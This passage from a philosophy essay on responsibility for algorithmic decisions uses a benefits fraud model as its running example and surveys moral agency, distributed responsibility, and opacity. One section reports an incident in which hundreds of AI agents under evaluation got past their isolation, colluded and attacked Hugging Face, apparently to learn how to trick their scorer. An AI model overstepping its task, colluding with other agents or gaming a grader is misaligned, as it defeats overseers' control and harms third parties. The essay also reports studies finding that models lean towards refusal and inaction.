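Floridi can reply that finding the source of an evil is a different task from deciding whom to blame for it. Search-and-rescue dogs do good without being responsible for it, since for them the search is a game. Oedipus killed his father despite trying hard not to, so on Floridi's reading he was the source of a terrible act but not morally responsible for it. Floridi calls such a source "accountable" and suggests repairing, isolating or deleting accountable programs, roughly as antivirus software does with infected files. This does not excuse the people who made the program, who he explicitly says have responsibilities of their own.

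*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply that adopts the same levels of abstraction, is stricter about those creators. It concludes that a designer remains responsible for what an agent does even if the agent becomes more autonomous by changing its own programming, and is fully responsible if the agent cannot modify the table that controls its behaviour.

Floridi's reply removes the apparent contradiction in "agency without responsibility", but some of the danger remains. He sees it as an advantage of his view that people can stop searching for a responsible individual when the source of an evil lies elsewhere. Sometimes they should stop, because there may be a responsibility gap and nobody to find. But an office that bought a bad model has an obvious interest in stopping early. "Accountable" is also a poor word for something that cannot give the claimant an account of itself.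 Engineers could repair the model just as quickly if it were called a moral factor, and that label would be harder to use as an excuse.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 1979, James Moor defended the idea that computers make decisions. His *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) divides machines into four classes by how much ethics they contain.

| Class | What puts a machine in it | Example |
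|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its use has moral consequences | Robot jockeys that replaced boys in camel races |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in safe or honest behaviour | Cash machine, autopilot |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents moral considerations and works out what to do from them | A program that weighs conflicting duties |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | An ordinary adult |

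A fraud model is an ethical-impact agent. It becomes an implicit ethical agent if its developers build in safeguards against harms such as flagging one nationality more than others. An explicit ethical agent would have to weigh the claimant's rent against the risk of fraud. The philosopher Misselhorn argues that at least some artificial systems can be moral agents in a basic sense, but agrees with Moor that they would still fall short of full ethical agents. On this view, machines can make moral decisions of a limited kind.

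Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser doubt that even a very good explicit ethical agent would be enough. Their *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) gives two arguments against weapons that choose their own targets. The first is that no list of rules can capture human moral judgment, so a machine that works by rules can't reproduce it. At the time, many people pictured an ethical machine as a program with the right principles typed in. Nobody writes such a list for a learned model, so this argument now has less force. They could answer that judgment also requires moral imagination, or the ability to perceive a fact as a moral consideration, and that no machine can have these, however it is built.

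Their second argument assumes that the machine always makes the right decision. A soldier who joins a just war only because he hates the enemy's ethnic group might follow every rule and kill only those he may lawfully kill, yet something is wrong with what he does, because he acts for a terrible reason. Purves and his co-authors think a machine resembles a second soldier, who is indifferent to the harm he causes and never counts it as a reason against doing anything. To act for a reason, an agent needs beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to recognise something as a reason, and they hold that machines have neither. A machine's moral decisions would therefore be deficient in at least one respect, even if all of them were correct.

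The central question is whether an internal state that works like a belief is a belief. Suppose a program stores the information that a claimant has small children, updates it when the children move out, and uses it to decide how quickly to release his money. A functionalist, who identifies mental states by what they do, could say that the program believes he has children and treats this as a reason. Purves and his co-authors would say that it only imitates someone who does both. Observing the program further can't resolve this, because both sides already agree about how it behaves.

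Still, why someone did the right thing matters in practice. A caseworker who confirms a correct flag because she dislikes the claimant's surname may well get the next case wrong. The same applies to machines, whether or not they have beliefs, so it makes sense to test whether their verdicts change with relevant or irrelevant facts.

### The comparison with companies

People already hold companies responsible, even though companies have no minds of their own. Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that companies and advanced AI systems are both non-human agents that can represent the world, have goals, and use those representations to pursue them. He tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, could be responsible moral agents under conditions drawn from his earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit. The agent must face a morally significant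 choice, be able to judge the options in moral terms, and have control over which one it takes.

A known puzzle about voting shows why a company's judgments are not simply those of its members. Suppose an appeal panel must decide whether a claimant committed fraud, which in this example requires both that he lived with a partner and that he knew he had to declare it.

| Panel member | Lived with a partner? | Knew he had to declare it? | Committed fraud? |
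|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each of the two conditions and draws its conclusion from the results, it finds that he committed fraud, although two of its three members think he did not. The panel's judgment follows from its procedure and its earlier findings, so nobody could work it out by counting the members' individual verdicts.

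This makes it plausible that an agent can hold a moral judgment that doesn't belong to any particular person. But the analogy is limited, because every member of the panel has a conscious mind and can understand what losing the money would mean. Consciousness therefore still plays a role in the panel's judgment, even though the panel has no mind of its own. An AI system has no such members. A company also has money to pay compensation, and directors who can appear before a court and apologise. List suggests that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability. For now, it is much easier to check whether somebody has taken on the liability.

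### Language-model agents

Language-model agents make these disagreements harder to avoid. An agent that clears a backlog of claims responds to what its tools return and keeps working without a person prompting each step. If it also keeps notes that change how it handles later files, a manager who watches it for a month will see it adapt, and it will meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria. This raises the matchbox problem again, because a developer can object that the numbers inside the model never changed and that the notes are only more input.

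By Johnson's criteria, the agent is not a moral agent as long as its purposes come from its developers and users. It may look like an explicit ethical agent in Moor's classification, because a language model can write a decent case for and against stopping a payment. But the arguments it writes may have little to do with what produced its decision, and a model's account of its own reasons is a poor guide to what did.

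A more basic test is whether answers stay consistent when a question is reversed. Someone who approves of a course of action on its merits should say "no" when asked whether she opposes it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with language models on questions of this kind. Their first study used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. A representative American sample of 285 people answered them, as did GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The second study, with 474 participants, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways, and the third, with 491, used everyday conflicts adapted from the forum Reddit.

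People tend to favour doing nothing over acting, and this omission bias was stronger in the models. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. On questions about helping others, human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before.

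The four models were also biased towards answering "no". In the Reddit scenarios, according to 404 Media, reversing the question produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" in people, and gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models. A model with a large gap can advise someone against leaving a meeting to help a roommate, then advise against staying when the question is reversed.

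The omission bias doesn't show that the models can't make moral decisions, since people who share it still make them. The bias towards "no" is more damaging to the claim that they can, because it makes the verdict depend partly on how the question is phrased and not only on the roommate. But people aren't perfectly consistent either, with a gap of 4.6 points, so the difference is one of degree.

To find the cause of the two biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The version with only its initial training on text showed neither bias, and neither did one that researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed both. The biases therefore probably came from the company's efforts to make the model behave well, though presumably nobody intended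 them. Johnson could fairly point out that even the model's mistakes result from human choices.

Results from any single question format can be over-interpreted. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers shifted when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments could not be upheld. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model, although those models were already a generation old.

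Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the bias from the moral view underneath it. He ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule or harms someone for the greater good. Let p₊ be the probability that a model supports this option when support means answering "yes", and p₋ the probability when support means answering "no". Then

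z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋,

where z estimates the model's moral stance and b estimates the pull of the word. A model that always answers "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so b is −1 and z is 0. It has a strong bias and no detectable stance. A model that supports the option however the question is phrased has b = 0 and z = 1.

The bias had not gone away, but it took different forms. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a combined pull of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the order of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a combined pull of −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary test with reversed questions. With neutral labels, however, it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming the proposition in the question. Reasoning changed these patterns but did not generally remove them, though every component was small in Claude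 Opus 5 at maximum reasoning.

But Huang also found that the models' ratings of each option on a numerical scale stayed fairly stable across different wordings. When the models stated a decision in their own words and a second model classified it, the results largely agreed with those ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. This is evidence that many of these models have a settled leaning on a dilemma, which a yes/no question can distort.

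A consistent leaning is still less than Purves and his co-authors require, since their indifferent soldier is consistent too. But it makes it hard to dismiss the newer models as just reacting to the wording. A welfare office that asks its agent only "Should this payment stop?" may never find out which way the agent leans. It would learn more by also asking whether the payment should continue, and by letting the agent answer in sentences.

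## How one outcome comes from many deciders

An agent's leanings and a fraud model's score matter to a claimant only because people have connected their output to a payment system. In the benefits case, people had made most of the relevant choices before the claimant filled in his form. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) calls for a clear chain of responsibility that links a system's decision to its user, owner, manufacturer and developer, and this chain is fairly long even for one stopped payment.

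### The chain behind a stopped payment

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Ministers and senior officials | Whether to look for deliberate fraud or for any overpayment | What counts as a sign of it |
| Data | Developers | Which past claims the model learns from | How the model will score claims unlike those |
| Cut-off | A manager | How suspicious a claim has to look | Which claimants will be above the line |
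| Purchase | The welfare office | Whether a flag holds up the money or only opens a file | What the caseworker will make of the file |
| Confirmation | A caseworker | Whether this payment stops | Whether the next similar claim gets a flag |

These choices overlap. Suppose ministers ask for a model that finds fraud. The office may have no reliable record of which past claims were fraudulent, only of which ones caseworkers rejected, so the developers train the model on rejections. The objective has then changed from finding fraud to predicting what caseworkers tend to reject, perhaps without anyone discussing it. The developers also have to decide how to treat past claims that nobody reviewed. If they treat them all as honest, they will train the model to treat undetected fraud as normal.

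If the office signs a purchase contract that gives it no right to inspect the model, it also limits what the caseworker can later tell a claimant about his flag.

Nobody in the first four rows chose this particular claimant. The model's score was the first thing to single him out, which may be why it is so tempting to say the system decided.

Dignum separates who makes a decision from who sets the values behind it. She describes four ways to arrange who makes the decision. A person can keep control, the machine can do its own moral reasoning, or the system can choose at random. The fourth, which she calls regulation, is to build the surroundings so that the system never faces the choice, as on a smart highway that controls the cars on it. Similarly, a welfare office could buy payment software that cannot withhold the part of a benefit that covers rent. Neither the model nor the caseworker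 could then stop that part, because someone else had already decided that it should always be paid.

### Who is flying the plane?

A chain of this kind can include machines as well as people. Rammert asks who is acting when an Airbus flies more than 200 tourists to Tenerife. His candidates are people such as the pilot, co-pilot, flight controller and airline; machines such as the engines, rudder and radar; and programs such as the autopilot and reservation software.

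Rammert finds four possible units on the human side alone: one person, a team on board, a scattered group of people who divide the work, and a company. Most people would name the pilot, who knows the destination and has command of the plane. The pilot works with a co-pilot and with controllers on the ground, and in some past accidents the communication between them determined whether planes collided. The airline could also be named, since it planned the route and the departure time, which makes the crew look like people carrying out its plan.

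An engineer might answer differently, because the autopilot measures and corrects the plane's height, speed and direction for most of the flight, and the automatic landing system sometimes prevents the pilot from intervening.

Rammert argues that an action seems to have a single author only because people cut it out of a longer stream of activity. Descartes gets the credit for "I think, therefore I am", but he had read and argued with other thinkers, printers reproduced the sentence, and generations of professors taught it. Naming only Descartes puts all of them "into brackets", meaning that it leaves them out of the account. Rammert grants that this simpler story is an efficient way to teach philosophy. In the benefits case, saying "the caseworker stopped the payment" leaves out the manager and the developers, and saying "the algorithm stopped the payment" leaves out all the people involved.

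His own answer is that the acting unit is the "hybrid constellation" of people, machines and programs, including how they share the work. He recommends treating them as one unit when their activities are too closely connected to study separately. This is good advice for a researcher who wants to explain why flights arrive or payments stop. It is less useful to a claimant, because she can't ask a whole constellation to reconsider her case. Bracketing is also sometimes justified. Investigators of a crash are right to ask whether the pilot ignored a warning, even though the engines also contributed to the flight. Bracketing becomes suspect when the people doing it benefit from it, as when a welfare office names the caseworker and omits the targets it set for her.

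*Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) extends the idea from action to responsibility. Its example, condensed from research projects in child psychiatry, is Noah, a boy who washes his hands compulsively. His family can join a study of a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance and alerts him when his stress rises. His therapists would rely on sensor data whose processing they barely understand or control, and would also depend heavily on parents and technicians. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility can't be attributed to separate actors, human or digital, and has to be understood as arising from the relations between them.

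The example shows that nobody in Noah's treatment can oversee all of it, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because several people can each be responsible for a part. The technicians can answer for whether the sensor works, and the therapists for recommending a device whose benefits are still uncertain. Kropp and Renner themselves ask whom people could appeal to when they need an exception, and a particular person has to be able to grant it.

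### Adopting a rule and confirming an output

Williamson (2021), in *AI as Mediator*, thinks people should look for whoever commissioned the technology. His example is a man who is tired of getting wet and adopts a rule of taking an umbrella whenever the forecast gives more than a 30 per cent chance of rain. He checks his phone every morning and follows the rule. Williamson argues that the man has delegated the daily choice to his phone but is still its author. If he leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked, he is responsible, because he chose to rely on the forecast and accepted a risk of up to 30 per cent.

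Delegating the decision to an explicit rule has an advantage over deciding by mood each morning, because the man can test the rule and adjust it. After a few months he can count how often he got wet and how often he carried an umbrella for nothing, and then change the 30 to 20.

Williamson applies the same reasoning to consequential decisions. Anyone who goes back far enough will find a person who commissioned the chain of technology, and he thinks this person is ultimately responsible. But in an office, a minister may have ordered a reduction in fraud, a senior official may have bought the model, and a manager may have set the cut-off, so going back "far enough" could lead to any of the three. It also matters who suffers from a bad rule. The man with the umbrella will soon notice if his rule is bad because he gets wet, whereas the manager's rule affects claimants she may never meet. She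 is still responsible for adopting it, but has much less reason to find out that it is bad.

The caseworker, by contrast, didn't adopt the rule. She only confirms its output, and she may be unable to judge whether that output is right. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls such an arrangement *quasi-automation*, meaning an effectively automatic system that includes a human only as a rubber stamp.

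One of Wagner's cases is the search of airline passengers at borders. Software combines booking records with social media data to estimate the probability that a passenger belongs to a certain group of criminals. Police officers set the probability above which they want to investigate, and other officers carry out the searches. Formally, the officer at the border decides whom to search, but Wagner thinks it very unlikely that this officer would ignore a lead. The police also use the searches to test whether the software is right, and a skipped search would spoil the test. His evidence for this is partly conversations with people who know the system, so the claim is plausible but not established. He adds that the officer is personally liable for mistakes, while no comparable framework held the software's developers liable.

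Time is often the most obvious problem. Wagner cites an estimate by the EU's border agency that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Studies of self-driving cars found that drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control from the automation, and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. If the car hands over five seconds before a crash, the driver is formally in charge but has too little time to regain even basic control.

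Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Four concern the operator's time, qualifications, support and access to relevant information. The others are whether she has to adapt to the system more than it adapts to her, how liable she is if it fails, and whether she has the authority to change its decisions and regularly does so. High liability is a warning sign because it suggests that the organisation included her mainly to have somebody to blame.

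These questions are sensible, but they don't provide a simple test. A caseworker who seldom overrules a very accurate model may still be examining every file carefully, so her agreement rate means little unless the model's error rate is also known. The criteria about information and agency can also conflict. The British department hides the risk score from its officials, which prevents them from deferring to it but also withholds information that might be relevant.

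Williamson and Wagner disagree less than they first seem to. Suppose a manager gives each caseworker 20 seconds per flag, and the caseworkers confirm nearly everything. They have not really decided these cases. But the manager has in effect adopted the rule "if the model flags a claim, stop the payment", and she is responsible for it whether or not she would describe it that way. Rubber-stamping therefore tends to shift the decision to whoever made a real check impossible. It doesn't always excuse the caseworker, though. If she has an hour for each file and spends 20 seconds on it, she has chosen to do her job that way.

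### One gamble or a hundred

A person who decides a single case and a person who sets a rule for many cases can reasonably want different things. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the resulting difficulty the *moral proxy problem*. Artificial agents that are not morally responsible themselves act on behalf of people, but it is often unclear which people. They could be proxies for "low-level" agents, such as the owner of a self-driving car or the human whose job the software has taken over, or for "high-level" agents, such as designers and regulators, who control many machines at once.

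Her main example is a rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. The expected number of lives saved at the second accident is

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5,

so a system that maximises the expected number will always go there. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose the first accident instead, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. They would be *risk-averse*, which means that they would accept a lower average result to avoid the chance of a very bad one.

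Now suppose a designer has to program the same choice for 100 emergencies at once, and success in one does not affect success in another. The safe option saves 100 people. The gamble saves 150 on average, and it does worse than the safe option only if it succeeds in 33 or fewer emergencies. Thoma puts the chance of that at under 0.5 per cent, and it works out to about 0.04 per cent. Choosing the safe option, which seemed reasonable in a single emergency, would now almost certainly save fewer people than the gamble, about 50 fewer on average.

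How quickly this happens depends on the gamble. Thoma also considers a version in which the chance of saving three people is only 34 per cent, so the expected number saved is 1.02. Over 100 emergencies, this gamble would do worse than the safe option about 46 per cent of the time, and that figure would fall below 1 per cent only after roughly 27,000 emergencies. A designer whose system will face the choice a few hundred times therefore has much less reason to ignore the cautious coordinator.

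The result also depends heavily on the emergencies being independent. If every rescue relies on the same wrong map, all 100 gambles may fail together, and repeating them gives no protection. Learned models can easily have this problem, because one model scores every claim and may make the same mistake about everyone in a shared house. A designer who counts on errors averaging out should first check that the errors are independent.

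In a welfare office, the caseworker is the low-level agent and the manager is the high-level one. If stopping a payment carries a 1 per cent risk that a family will lose its home, the caseworker may refuse to take that risk with the family whose file she is reading. A manager whose rule stops 10,000 payments can expect about 100 families to lose their homes, so she can't tell herself that everyone will probably be fine.

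Many writers say that users and designers share responsibility for what such systems do. Thoma thinks her argument makes this harder to maintain. Suppose cars are programmed to be as cautious as their owners would like, and more people die overall. It seems unfair to blame the designers for those deaths. But if cars are programmed for the best overall outcome, it seems unfair to blame an owner whose car took a gamble she would have refused. The machine can follow only one of these policies, so either the designers or the owners will have to accept one that looks wrong from their position.

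Sharing responsibility may still be possible if people are responsible for different things. A designer can answer for the attitude to risk that she built into the car, and an owner for having driven it with worn tyres. But somebody has to choose the attitude to risk first. Thoma argues that following the users may mean more deaths, while following the designers or regulators gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make for themselves. She adds that the standard design method, maximising the expected score on a fixed objective, already favours the high-level view, so many designers have taken a side without discussing it.

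### Many hands

Even when everyone in a chain has made a real choice, it can be difficult to hold any of them responsible. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recounts the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 warning that computers were eroding accountability. She named four barriers to accountability. One was *many hands*, the difficulty of attributing moral responsibility for an outcome that many people helped to cause. The other three were treating software bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

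The phrase "many hands" is older than the worry about computers. The reference entry *The Problem of Many Hands* lists a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson on the moral responsibility of public officials. Welfare offices divided decisions among many people long before they used software.

In the benefits case, everyone may have a partly true excuse. The developers didn't know that the office would hold payments while it investigated. The manager knew about the holds but had never heard that the model did badly on shared houses. The caseworker had seen several such mistakes, but she could neither change the model nor find out who had built it. Together they knew enough to prevent the harm, but no single person did. According to Kropp and Renner, this problem gets worse the less coordinated a network is, because the participants know too little about one another.

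Machine learning adds people whose part in the outcome is especially hard to trace. Some of the caseworkers whose past rejections trained the model will have left without knowing that anyone would use their decisions this way, and it would be harsh to blame them. The manager's ignorance is harder to excuse, because she could have learned where the model performs badly by making one phone call to the developers.

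### The Hugging Face incident

The many deciders behind one outcome can be mostly software. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents' hacking skills when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August with a researcher from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

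According to the investigators, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than in stealing the answers. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents most often wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it. Some were looking for solutions to their own tasks instead. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

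The word "seemed" is appropriate because the evidence is limited. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". The data was missing a small part of the activity of the agents under investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions apart from what they note in the text. The account of the motive rests largely on what the agents under investigation wrote about themselves, which may not be what drove them. The number of participants is probably more reliable than the explanation of why they took part.

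The 700 agents may not be 700 separate deciders. This raises a question that Thoma attributes to the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, about where one artificial agent ends and another begins. According to Greenblatt, most of the activity came from many runs of a single internal OpenAI model, while a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent. Each run had its own task and its own record of events, which is a reason to count the runs separately. But agreement among 700 agents is much less striking when most are copies with the same training than agreement among 700 people who decided independently. Like 100 rescues that rely on the same map, the copies' choices are not independent of one another.

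Saying that "the agents attacked Hugging Face" also leaves out the people involved. Someone at OpenAI chose the test, and others decided how to separate the agents and who would watch them. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Their report therefore describes what the agents did in detail but leaves most of the human decisions behind it unexamined.

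## Why the workings of a system stay unknown

When people don't fully know why a system behaved as it did, what they can do about it depends on the source of their ignorance. A claimant whose payment stops may have only a letter to go on, and could learn a lot if the office told him more. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face already had most of the records, including more than a thousand transcripts, and could still only say what "seemed" to have motivated the agents.

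### Opaque to whom

Most philosophers still build on the definition of opacity that Humphreys (2009) gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. These are roughly the steps that matter for knowing how the result came about and whether it is right. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

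Because opacity is defined relative to a person and a time, the same fraud model can be opaque to a claimant but not to its developer, and it can stop being opaque to the claimant once someone explains it. But a system counts as opaque to anyone who doesn't know even one of the relevant elements, so by this standard most people's fridges are opaque to them. Humphreys says that readers can define partial and full opacity for themselves. For practical purposes, a scale is more useful than a yes or no.

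People also differ in what they consider relevant. One mathematician may need a certain step to accept a proof, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

Humphreys thinks the simulations that scientists use to study things like the weather are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed is not the problem. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but anyone can examine its steps afterward.

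Complexity is harder to overcome. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have "a mountain of computer tape" but couldn't recognise turbulence or temperature in it. A complete record can therefore leave someone without the knowledge they wanted, and the same may be true of a thousand transcripts.

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the humans who deal with them. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the people involved. He may be right about cases where no amount of training would help. But Humphreys's definition, which ties opacity to a person, is more useful for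 working out who could have known what, because calling a model "a black box" hides the fact that its developer can see far more of it than the claimant can.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

In an influential 2016 article, the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system's workings secret. The person who wants to understand the system may lack the technical skill. Or the system may be a learned model so large that its mathematics, which adjusts a huge number of quantities at once, does not match how people reason. The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity, but adds that her third source is a variant of the opacity Humphreys describes.

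Secrecy is the easiest cause of ignorance about a system to remove, since whoever keeps the secret can reveal it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow opacity" and gives the example of a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", though the bank could find out the reasons. The British welfare department's secrecy about some of its selection criteria is also shallow opacity.

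These sources often occur together. If a court ordered the office in the benefits case to publish its model, the claimant would probably be unable to read it. If a charity lent him an engineer, she might be able to read every number in the model and still not know why it flagged him. Publishing the code therefore helps less than it seems to. An office that doesn't want to answer can also blame the complexity of its model, and the claimant can't easily tell whether that is the real reason.

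### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel is interested in the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access, so she sets aside secrecy and lack of skill. She distinguishes three things these people might know. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program follows, meaning the high-level rules that turn input into output. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened in a particular run of the program, including the hardware and data it used.

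People who truthfully say they know how a program works may know different things about it. Suppose a rule-based program flags every claim whose bank account already appears on another claim. The official who asked for this rule knows the algorithm, but she may not know that the code compares account numbers without the sort code that identifies the branch, so it treats two strangers with the same number at different banks as one person. A programmer who knows this may still not know that the program loaded an old list of accounts on Tuesday night and so flagged a man whose sister had closed their joint account.

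Even programs that people write by hand can lose functional transparency. Climate models grow as scientists attach new parts for oceans, ice or vegetation, and programmers often make the parts fit with *kludges*, local fixes that work but have no theoretical justification. After enough kludges, it becomes hard to say what rule the whole program follows. A benefits program patched after every change in the law could easily become hard to understand in the same way.

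Creel notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the training produces. Developers usually know the first very well but have trouble understanding the second, which can matter a great deal. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, keep only 100 of the 600 million collisions they detect each second. When Creel wrote, some of them were considering deep learning for this sorting. Others called the change "a nightmare" because nobody would be able to reconstruct why such a program had kept one collision and discarded another. A fraud model raises a similar worry about the claims it lets through, since no caseworker opens those files. The office could still check a sample of them, whereas the discarded collisions are gone.

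The table applies Burrell's sources and Creel's distinctions to the benefits case, assuming that the office bought a neural network from an outside developer.

| Person | Main obstacle | Algorithm | Code | This run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Secrecy, then skill and scale | Does not know it | Does not know it | Knows what he put on the form |
| Caseworker | Secrecy and skill | Does not know it | Does not know it | Sees the file and the flag |
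| Agency | The developer's secrecy, and skill | Knows the cut-off but not the learned rule | Knows it only if the contract gives access | Has the score, if it keeps records |
| Developer | Scale | Knows the training procedure but can't put the learned rule into words | Knows it | Can repeat it with a saved model and claim |

The last column is the easiest to improve, because storing the claim, the score and the version of the model that produced the score does not require understanding a neural network.

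### Fixed rules and changing ones

The developer's difficulty needs more explanation, because she built the model and has the code. Kaminski begins with what he calls classical technology, which turns an input into an output by a rule that is supposed to stay the same. For example, when someone presses a light switch, the light should come on. If it doesn't, people are entitled to assume that something is broken.

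Someone has a *practical* understanding of a device if they know what will happen when they operate it in a given way. They have an *epistemic* understanding if they also know why. People can use most technology with only a practical understanding, and this rarely causes trouble because someone else, such as an electrician, has an epistemic one.

Learning systems change their own rules, so m may be followed by p on one occasion and by q or r on another. This makes practical understanding harder to acquire and keep. A caseworker who has noticed over the years that shared addresses lead to flags may find that they no longer do after the developers retrain the model. Kaminski accepts that users may hardly notice such changes, since a translation program still translates at the press of a button even if it now translates the same sentence differently.

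However, changing rules can't fully explain why a system's workings stay unknown. Many fraud-detection models follow a fixed rule between retrainings, yet they are no easier to understand during that time. A tax office may change its rules every April and still publish them all in a booklet.

Kaminski compares two ways of learning. In the first, an algorithm builds a decision tree from a bank's records to predict which customers will repay a loan. The tree might first divide customers by credit history, then divide each group by savings or type of job. It can become very large, and it is hard to know whether it is the best possible tree. But an expert can usually trace a customer's path through it and identify the branch where the bank turned her down.

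The second is a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. It divides an image into 28 × 28 squares and so has 784 inputs, one for the darkness of each square. Two hidden layers of 16 units follow, and then 10 outputs, one for each digit. Every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, and each connection has a weight. Each unit after the inputs also has a number of its own, called a bias. The training therefore has to set

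(784 × 16) + (16 × 16) + (16 × 10) + (16 + 16 + 10) = 13,002 numbers.

The developer can print out all 13,002 of the network's numbers. But a weight of 0.37 does not stand for a loop, a straight line or anything else, and its effect depends on the other numbers in ways that can't be worked out by simply adding their separate effects. Kaminski borrows a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who said he understood an equation if he could tell what would happen in given circumstances without solving it. An expert can often do this with the decision tree, but with the network she has to feed in the image and see what comes out. Large language models have billions of such numbers.

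Kaminski concludes that neural networks are *mathematically* opaque, even to experts. He contrasts this with *social* opacity, which comes from the division of labour, and *technical* opacity, which comes from using finished tools without retracing how they work. In both cases, somebody else has the missing knowledge and could in principle share it, whereas with mathematical opacity there may be no such person. He adds that nothing rules out future methods that would let people follow a network's decisions in much more detail.

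### What the numbers represent

Humphreys returned to this problem in his later work on neural networks, under the name *representational opacity*. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) explains that most parts of an ordinary scientific model are local, meaning that each stands for something in the world, such as temperature or pressure. In a deep neural network, the representation is *distributed*, so many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps to represent many features. The representation is also *implicit*, so people would have to infer what it refers to, and they often don't know how.

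Before deep learning, specialists usually chose the features themselves. A psychiatrist might tell developers to measure the thickness of the cortex in brain scans, because psychiatrists know how to interpret it. Many networks now construct their own features from the raw image, and these may not correspond to anything psychiatrists have a word for. Humphreys thought some of these features could refer to real aspects of the world that humans cannot interpret.

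A model can also rely on information unrelated to what it is meant to detect. Ratti mentions networks that sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information in the image. A fraud model could do something similar if one local office had scanned all its past fraud cases on the same faulty machine. The model would score well on old claims, and nobody reading its weights would notice that it was detecting marks from the scanner rather than fraud.

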